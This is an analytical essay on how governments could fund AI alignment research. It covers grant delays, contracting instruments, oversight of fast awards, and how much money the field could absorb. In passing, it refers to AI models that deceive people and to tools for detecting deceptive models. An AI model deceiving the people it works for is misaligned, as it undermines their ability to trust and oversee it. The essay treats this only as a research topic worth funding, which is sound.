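After a program manager chooses a project, the researchers usually can't hire anyone until they have a signed agreement. The wait does more harm in alignment than in most fields because the systems that researchers study change so fast. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026. If a researcher had sent NSF a proposal about the first version that May, and NSF had taken its average of six and a half months to answer, the third version would already have been out.

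Findings can age just as quickly, as several of the Inverse Scaling Prize's winning entries did once larger models appeared. Suppose, with invented figures, that the value of a result halves every h months. After a delay of d months, the share of its value that remains is

2^(−d/h).

A result about current models, with h = 12, would lose 31% of its value during NSF's average wait. A result in a slower field, with h = 48, would lose 9%. A funder that decided in one month could accept projects 27% less valuable on average in the fast-aging field and still do as well as one with NSF's average wait, but only about 8% less valuable in the slower field. Theory ages more slowly than tests of current models. A proof about when honest debaters win might outlast several generations of models, so a funder can take longer to decide on it, unless the funder expects decisive progress in AI within a few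 years.

### How long the money takes

NSF took an average of 6.49 months to decide on a proposal in fiscal 2025, up from 5.87 the year before, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. Its target for 2026 and 2027 is six months. The 2025 figure mostly excludes that autumn's government shutdown, because the fiscal year ended on 30 September. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruptions to federal science funding, counted 38 business days without new NSF grants around the shutdown. It also recorded pauses of about two weeks when the fiscal year changed in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

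Successful applicants may wait longer than the average applicant. An official at one unnamed university put the wait for its successful NSF proposals at 395 days, according to *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026), written for the association that represents leading research universities. The figure covers only that university in an unusually bad year. But one cause of delay could easily apply to alignment. FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026) reports that NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies, and alignment is both.

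At NIH, an advisory council considers each application after peer review, and then staff check for financial conflicts, overlap with other grants and compliance with safety rules. Getting from application to project start usually takes 10 to 12 months but can take 20, according to *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date*, a guide from NIAID, NIH's infectious-disease institute. Unsuccessful applicants generally receive an automated notice about 14 months after the council date, according to NIH's *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026).

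DARPA aims to be much faster. Its Defense Sciences Office tries to make awards within 120 days of posting a notice under *Disruptioneering* (2025). Under its standing call, *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), the office promises awards of up to $2 million within 30 days of selection if the applicant accepts preset terms.

| Funder | Period measured | Time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
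| NSF | Proposal to decision | 6.5 months on average | Record, fiscal 2025 |
| NIH's infectious-disease institute | Application to project start | Usually 10 to 12 months | Its own guidance |
| Alignment Project | Launch to announcement of winners | Six to seven months | Record, 2025–26 |
| DARPA, Disruptioneering | Public notice to award | Under four months | Goal |
| DARPA, awards up to $2 million on preset terms | Selection to award | 30 days | Goal |

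These periods start and stop at different points, and DARPA's figures are the times it promises. The Defense Department's median time from solicitation to award fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, according to Federal News Network, but that is not much help in checking DARPA's figures because it covers all contracts and orders above $250,000, including routine purchases.

### Four legal instruments

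A US agency can choose among four kinds of agreement. A grant supports work that benefits the public, and the researcher runs the work. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff are substantially involved. Universities usually receive one of these two, under government-wide rules on budgets, allowable costs and audits. A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook. The fourth kind, the other transaction (OT), is generally subject to neither set of rules.

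A standard research contract goes roughly like this:

1. The agency publishes a call and normally leaves it open for at least 45 days.
2. Officials evaluate the proposals and select some.
3. They check the winners' estimated costs, including wage rates, suppliers' quotes and subcontractors' documents.
4. The two sides negotiate the price and terms, many of which the regulation fixes.
5. The recipient does the work and bills the government for its costs.

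DARPA contracts of this kind require an accounting system that government auditors have reviewed (Nuckols, *DARPA Contracting*, 2025). A new alignment nonprofit with five employees is unlikely to have one.

An OT removes the 45-day minimum, most of the prescribed terms and the special accounting. The agency and the recipient can agree on a fixed payment for each milestone, so officials have less need to examine every cost. NSF's usual grant rules also don't apply to its OTs, as its staff noted when announcing what became X-Labs.

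Flexible agreements still carry many requirements. NSF requires conflict-of-interest statements from X-Labs teams, screens their leaders' foreign ties and bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from senior roles. Because payment depends on milestones, a team can also sign quickly and still wait for money. By default, DARPA expects recipients of its research OTs to pay half the cost where practicable, which few alignment nonprofits could do. Its prototype OTs are easier for them, because a nonprofit research institution's participation can satisfy the law without any cost sharing. A "prototype" can be a proof of concept or software, so this route could pay for a tool that detects deceptive models, but it would be a poor fit for theoretical work.

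A section of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, lets NSF use grants, contracts, cooperative agreements, cash prizes and other transactions (OTs) for the work of its technology directorate. Program directors there can choose projects by internal review instead of outside peer review, and NSF can appoint them for limited terms. NSF could therefore run something close to an ARPA program on alignment without a new law, if the technology directorate took it on.

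### How DARPA got its authority

Most of what people say about the early years comes from Rick Dunn, DARPA's first general counsel. He also advocates for OTs and founded an institute that teaches officials to use them, according to GW Law's *Interview with Richard (“Rick”) Dunn*.

In Statecraft's *How to Buy Stuff Like DARPA Does*, Dunn traces other transactions to Paul Dembling, the lawyer who wrote NASA's founding act of 1958. Dembling added the words "such other transactions as may be necessary" so that NASA could make agreements that fit no existing category. AT&T used such an agreement in 1962 to have NASA launch Telstar 1, its privately owned communications satellite. Dunn had negotiated similar agreements at NASA before moving to DARPA in 1987. When Congress asked DARPA for a report on pay for scientists, Dunn added a section asking for flexible contracting. Some retired defense leaders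 then urged the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee to support it, and Congress granted the authority in 1989, for research only.

DARPA signed its first agreement under this authority in April 1990, with a startup that made chips from gallium arsenide instead of silicon. The agreement was about five pages long and gave the government a share of any commercial success. The program manager, Arati Prabhakar, sat in on the company's board meetings instead of requiring standard reports. When the company publicized the deal, it looked as though the government had bought part of a private firm. The Pentagon removed DARPA's director and sent all later agreements to procurement officials for review, which Dunn says slowed DARPA for a year and a half. DARPA began using the authority heavily only after Congress gave the agency half a billion dollars for programs to help defense companies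 adapt to the end of the Cold War.

The Energy Department had similar authority from 1977, according to Dunn, but Congress had to press it in 2005 to use the power. Officials who expect to be blamed for an unusual agreement will keep using standard ones. An alignment program that wanted to use other transactions would therefore need a senior official willing to defend the first one that went wrong.

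### What the auditors found

The Defense Department's spending through other transaction agreements (OTs) for prototypes and production rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department could not tell how often prototypes led to production because it counted production OTs but did not track standard production contracts that grew out of prototype OTs. The department agreed to fix this.

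GAO also warned that OTs could weaken oversight of costs. Of 18 weapon programs it examined, 10 planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts gave them a better view of contractors' costs and reduced the risk of overpaying.

The audit left out research OTs, the kind closest to alignment work, and an interpretability project has no production run. The tracking problem would still apply, because an agency that doesn't record what happened after each award can't learn whether its fast awards did better or worse than its slow ones.

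### Paying through a nonprofit administrator

An agency can also sign one agreement with an administrator that handles many small awards. The Defense Department routed about half of its prototype OT spending from 2021 to 2024 through consortia of companies, universities and nonprofits. A management organization recruits the members, sends out calls for proposals and passes on the money. AI Forge works in a similar way, with Riverside Research as the administrator.

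This spares the agency from negotiating every award, and one administrator can use the same terms for all of them. The administrator charges a fee, but the time saved can be worth more than the fee. In the example above, where results lose half their value in a year, a month's delay reduces their value by about 6%, so a 5% fee would be worth paying to save one month.

The arrangement also makes spending harder to follow. GAO's list of top recipients shows $15.5 billion going to one consortium manager, Advanced Technology International, which passed most of the money to others. The agency's legal agreement is with the administrator, so a program manager who wants to change a university's project may have to go through the administrator. AI Forge could avoid much of this by publishing every subcontract's recipient, amount and milestones.

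### ARIA's exemptions

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 exempted ARIA from ordinary public procurement rules when it buys goods and services for its research. Ministers wanted ARIA to be able to commission work as quickly as a private funder. Grants were never subject to those rules, so the exemption matters most when ARIA hires a company or commissions a team to build something specific, as ARPA managers often do.

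Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from most public bodies. The government argued that answering requests would burden a small agency, and that people could still request information from the universities and ministries that dealt with it. The Campaign for Freedom of Information and opposition MPs objected that an agency with hundreds of millions of pounds and a high tolerance for failure needed more scrutiny. DARPA, the model for ARIA, answers requests under the equivalent US law.

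The critics have the better argument. British public bodies outside central government can refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of searching. Even 100 requests a year at that limit would take 1,800 hours, about one full-time job, plus time to decide what to withhold. That is a small cost for an agency with a £59 million program in this field alone.

The public knows why ARIA canceled its £18 million funding call mainly because ARIA chose to explain itself. The interview with Dalrymple was unusually frank, but rejected applicants have no right to see the emails or scores behind the decision. ARIA must still publish annual accounts, which the National Audit Office audits, but they only show where money went and can't reveal whether a director ignored good advice.

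### Does speed produce better research?

The best-known quick program is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to pay for research on COVID-19. An application took less than half an hour, and the founders initially promised an answer within 48 hours. The program eventually gave out more than $50 million. In a survey the founders published in 2021, 64% of the recipients who answered said their project would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months.

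The program had no control group, so nobody knows how much of this work rejected applicants did anyway. Recipients also had reason to speak well of their funder. The founders were giving out private money in an emergency, when many scientists had dropped their other work, and most applicants already had laboratories. A 48-hour decision would be riskier for an unknown alignment team that had to be built from scratch.

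Delays can also lead an agency to rush its spending later. With three months left in fiscal 2026, NIH still had about half of its budget for outside research to commit, according to AAMC (2026), the association of American medical schools. In the same position a year earlier, NIH relied heavily on funding several years of a project at once, which commits money quickly but leaves less for new projects.

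A funder could test the effect of faster contracting by selecting winners as usual, then randomly giving half of them contracts within 30 days and putting the rest through the normal process. After two years, outside researchers could compare the results without knowing which group each project was in. This would measure the effect of getting money sooner, but not the effect of selecting winners faster.

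### Moving checks instead of dropping them

Some safeguards delay contracts only because agencies apply them late. DARPA attaches model agreements to its calls and advises applicants to include wage rates, quotes and subcontractors' documents with their proposals. This shortens the questioning after selection without reducing the information the government sees.

When funders ask for paperwork before choosing winners, losing applicants spend time on paperwork they won't need. Suppose it takes each applicant 20 hours. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applicants, so requiring the paperwork from all of them would have taken nearly 290 hours of applicants' time per award. Requiring it only from the 101 shortlisted teams would have taken 34 hours per award, about an eighth as much, and kept most of the gain in speed.

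Other checks do slow down funding. A second opinion on whether a $20 million project makes sense takes weeks and must come before the money is spent. For a $200,000 experiment, an agency could reasonably skip that review and audit a random sample of finished projects instead.

### What a flexible law can't speed up

Contracting authorities don't help an agency whose funding has stopped, as NSF's did during the shutdown. Agencies also need people to process awards. Universities told Agarwal that payments had slowed because agencies had lost the staff who handled them.

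Universities can be slow too. Their contracting offices have to accept the terms on intellectual property, publication and liability, and DARPA's 30-day option works only for applicants who accept its terms as written. GovSignals advises AI Forge teams that include several universities to have subcontracting procedures ready in advance. A university could also have its lawyers review the model agreement before any of its researchers apply.

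Checks on foreign researchers matter more in alignment than in many defense fields because so many alignment researchers work outside the country where they were born. At AI Forge, participants who aren't US citizens, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and two identity documents and get approval before they can join the pitch phase. For unclassified basic research, DARPA's Disruptioneering program assesses key researchers' foreign ties before making a final award. Agencies could start such checks at the shortlist stage, but they can't safely skip them for work on how to attack or control advanced models.

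AI Forge sets no fixed limit on computing per project. But a team that needs to examine the internals of an unreleased model must still reach an agreement with the company that owns it, and no federal contracting law covers that negotiation.

Suppose a hypothetical program takes two months to choose a team, three to sign the agreement, four for the team to hire and three to arrange access to a model. An OT that cut the signing to one month would reduce the total from 12 months to 10. Arranging model access before publishing the call would save three months under any of the four legal instruments.

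## How much public money alignment research can use well

Even with good managers and fast contracts, a government could offer alignment researchers more money than they can use well. A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money it can take in before further spending produces little additional good research. In alignment, it depends on the number of researchers, supervisors and grant reviewers, and on access to computing power and the newest models. Money expands some of these much faster than others. An agency can rent computing power within days, but a doctoral student needs about four years of training, and usually several more before supervising anyone. Funding also cannot secure access to an unreleased model if its owner refuses.

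### How many researchers, and how much money

Nobody keeps an official count of alignment researchers. Organizations known for technical AI safety had about 600 full-time researchers in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022. About 500 more people worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy. Over the longer run the technical group has grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach nearly 800 by December 2026. In a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Marcus Abramovitch estimated that the two groups together had about 1,400 people by May 2026.

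These figures leave out many academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and many Chinese groups. They also include only 40 researchers at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. But technical AI safety includes security and tests for dangerous abilities, so only part of it is alignment research. A fair guess is that there are between 500 and 1,500 alignment researchers.

Funding has grown much faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million, and donors are expected to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. That is more than three times as much, in a year when the number of researchers probably rose by about a quarter. Grantees won't spend all of it in 2026. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

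An extra $500 million a year from governments would pay for about 1,430 full-time researchers at $350,000 each, the midpoint cost per person at an FRO, including equipment. That is nearly twice the 800 or so people in technical AI safety, most of whom already have jobs. If one experienced researcher can supervise five others, about 240 of the 1,430 would have to be supervisors. UK AISI found only 101 proposals worth shortlisting in its worldwide call.

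### Sudden money in other fields

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The increase was 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The government then nearly froze the budget, and by 2007 inflation had made it worth 6.6% less than in 2004.

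The freeze hit young scientists hardest. Laboratories had hired many more postdocs during the boom, but the number of lab heads had barely changed. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that between 2003 and 2006 the success rate for researchers seeking their first main NIH grant fell from 20.5% to 14.7%, while the rate for previous winners fell from 35.1% to 23.6%. Researchers responded by submitting more proposals, which gave reviewers more work.

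Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about the same rate. But nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and a count of papers would miss an improvement in their quality.

Their explanation borrows a model of how businesses invest. If K is the number of researchers in a field, I the number of recruits in a year and δ the share of researchers who leave each year, then

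Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁.

Suppose a field has 800 researchers, 10% leave each year, and a government wants 1,600. The field could reach that number in one year or grow by 200 a year for four years.

| Year | Recruits needed to double in one year | Recruits needed to double in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 280 |
| 2 | 160 | 300 |
| 3 | 160 | 320 |
| 4 | 160 | 340 |
| 5 | 160 | 160 |

After funding doubles in one year, hiring falls by more than 80%, just as students attracted by the boom finish their training. Opening five laboratories at once is also probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend steady growth. They also suggest adding a little to each grant for a reserve that universities could use to support researchers when budgets level off.

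Alignment may already have the same imbalance. AI safety fellowships could produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while Abramovitch estimates that 1,400 people work in the whole field.

Slow growth also means less research early on. In the example, the fast route provides 1,200 more researcher-years over the first four years, an increase of 23%. A government that expects decisive AI progress within that time might accept the later slump, but only if it could find 880 good recruits at once.

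A sudden increase in funding can also raise researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay. He found that government spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering, and concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30–50% too high. If a salary budget grows by 50% and pay rises by 20%, it buys only 25% more research.

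Companies without government money then have to pay more as well. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers who must pay more for electrical engineers. Public alignment grants would probably have little effect on pay at AI companies, which is already far above what governments offer. But the grants could easily raise pay at nonprofits and universities, which recruit from the same small group. Coefficient Giving already encourages some grantees to budget for higher salaries. Higher salaries are worth funding if they bring someone over from product work at an AI company, but they achieve much less if they move an alignment researcher from one nonprofit to another.

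### What it costs to change a researcher's subject

A government could avoid some of these problems by recruiting established researchers from nearby fields. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what this costs from scientists' responses to NIH calls on particular topics. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that even a fairly small change of direction required a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* gives a much lower premium, about 65%, in its summary of the study.

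A 65% premium for alignment research would raise the cost per person to about $580,000, and $500 million would pay for about 870 researchers instead of 1,430. If the cost per person quadrupled, the same sum would pay for about 360. Myers also reports in the published version that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

According to the American Economic Association's summary, money mattered less than how close a topic was to a scientist's earlier work. Calls for alignment research should therefore include questions that economists, cryptographers or verification experts can answer with their existing methods, as UK AISI's list did. But the finding also suggests that many applicants will relabel their existing work. A machine-learning group that studies reliability could call its next project alignment, which would raise the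 official count of alignment researchers even though the group's work hadn't changed.

Many of the scientists who responded to NIH's calls went back to their old interests when the money ended, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Two-year grants may therefore bring researchers into the field only temporarily.

### Are good projects going without money?

People who want to spend more can point to specific unfunded projects. UK AISI turned down 41 shortlisted teams. Reviewers at a small fund called grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 of 581 applications when it had money for 33. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that five organizations, including the testing groups METR and Apollo Research, could each use another $10 million.

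There are funding gaps, but they are small compared with $500 million a year. At each fund's average grant size, funding the rejected teams would have cost about $25 million at UK AISI and less than $2 million at grantmaking.ai. Alexander's five organizations add $50 million, and not all of them do alignment research.

Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving, gave several reasons why good organizations can lack money. Some want donors other than Coefficient, and others are waiting for its staff to find time to look at them. A government could help both groups. But it might also fund projects that Coefficient, the best-informed donor, declined because it judged them worthwhile but a worse use of money than its other options.

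Computing could use far more money. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, a team running 1,000 chips all year would spend about $26 million, so ten such teams would use more than half of the $500 million. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project fund. But researchers who can use only open models can't check whether their results hold for the newest closed ones, however many chips they have.

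### Supervisors and reviewers

Supervisors seem scarcer than money or newcomers. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS, the training program for newcomers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in AI safety. Many technical organizations had too few senior people to train junior ones, even when they had funding. They therefore hired only people who could work almost unsupervised, which kept out those who most needed experience. Most interviewees belonged to the AI safety community and may underrate professors who have supervised students for decades in other subjects.

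*Industrializing a small field* (2026) cites a claim that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants for lack of mentors. The essay argues for rapid expansion modeled on the Manhattan Project. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because that project could hire many experienced physicists, chemists and engineers and give them a goal they all understood. An alignment crash program could do the same for formal verification, but would struggle to do so for the supervision of systems more capable than people.

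The evidence is mixed on whether there are too few grantmakers. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, distributing $500 million in a year would take about 17 more grantmakers, equal to a third of the roughly 50 already in the field. Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage, since 50 grantmakers for 1,400 workers is one for every 28. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that much of the work is finding people to start new organizations, which takes longer than judging applications.

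A funder can have very few people to review proposals. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, was due to decide on two AI safety calls by summer 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of its AI safety program had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and the bulletin estimates that only about two of the foundation's staff work on AI safety. The delay may have had causes other than a shortage of staff.

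### Would public money add anything?

A grant achieves little if the work would have happened anyway, an issue economists call additionality. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten proposed that governments reward program managers for choosing socially beneficial projects and stop rewarding them for projects that companies would have undertaken without a subsidy. Wallsten conceded that this would be difficult. In alignment, nobody outside a company can see which experiments it would have run without public money.

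Public research can also lead companies to spend more. Freeman and Van Reenen note that basic research may "crowd in" applied research, though at some point the two compete for the same money. For example, a public result on why models deceive people could persuade companies to fund work to turn it into a training method. If the government funded the training method directly, its money would be more likely to replace company money. Public programs can also attract contributions from companies, as the Alignment Project did with OpenAI's gift.

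If a government funds a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded, Coefficient can spend its money on its next choice, so the government adds only the progress from that next choice. Suppose that Coefficient's best remaining projects produce 10 units of progress per million dollars and the next-best produce 6. If the government spends $10 million on the best ones, it adds 60 units of progress, not 100.

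This effect would grow if donors' wealth grew. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that hundreds of billions of dollars in AI fortunes will become available soon, faster than anyone can use them. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario, explicitly not a forecast, in which donors offer $6.84 billion for AI safety in 2028 but the field can use only $0.92 billion responsibly and doesn't catch up until 2033. The $0.92 billion figure is doubtful. Coefficient alone expects to commit more than that in 2026, so either the scenario is too cautious or some of today's money is already going to weak projects.

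Nearly all the money in Chuzeville's main scenario comes from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. If investors lost faith in AI companies, both sources could shrink at once, and the people the boom had drawn in would be in the position of NIH's postdocs. Public money could be steadier, though a legislature can also cut a budget suddenly, and it doesn't depend on the success of the companies whose models the researchers study. These seem better reasons for public funding than a shortage of money.

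By a rough estimate, alignment research could use another $150 million a year of public money now. About $75 million would cover the unfunded projects already described, and the rest could buy computing and pay for new supervisors. If this amount grew by 35% a year, it would reach about $500 million in the fifth year. Most of that growth would depend on whether new people had become good supervisors by then.

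### Could AI systems do the work instead?

AI systems that do research could make the field less limited by its number of researchers. AI agents have already beaten experienced researchers at reducing well-measured failures such as sycophancy, and AI has solved well-known open problems in mathematics. How far these results extend to whole research programs is disputed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

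A month later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved sharply the other way in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. According to The News International (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The reports are not a clean test of the same claim, because faster work on some tasks may not speed up a laboratory's overall progress.

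If AI does a share s of a project's work k times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI does 80% of a project's work 10 times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster, because people would still spend as long as before choosing the problem, checking the results and deciding what to do next.

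The managers Teichman interviewed expected something similar. They thought that within two to five years, organizations would need fewer junior people for technical work and would value research taste and the ability to direct AI systems more. They also said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than junior engineers, who often accept badly designed code.

In that case a government could spend more money on fewer people. Suppose a researcher directs 50 agents, each using $20,000 of computing a year. With the $350,000 for the researcher, that comes to $1.35 million, so $500 million would support about 370 researchers instead of 1,430. The money would be easier to spend, but each researcher's choice of problem would commit nearly four times as much of it.

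The agents would also take over the routine experiments through which junior researchers now learn to tell good work from bad. If companies and nonprofits stopped hiring juniors for this reason, fewer people would be able to supervise the agents a few years later. A government could pay for the training, with grants that let junior researchers run their own small projects under an experienced supervisor even when an agent could do the work more cheaply. How much of this training is worth funding depends heavily on how soon AI can do the supervising. If the AI Futures Project is right, it may already do so by the time a doctoral student who starts in 2027 graduates.
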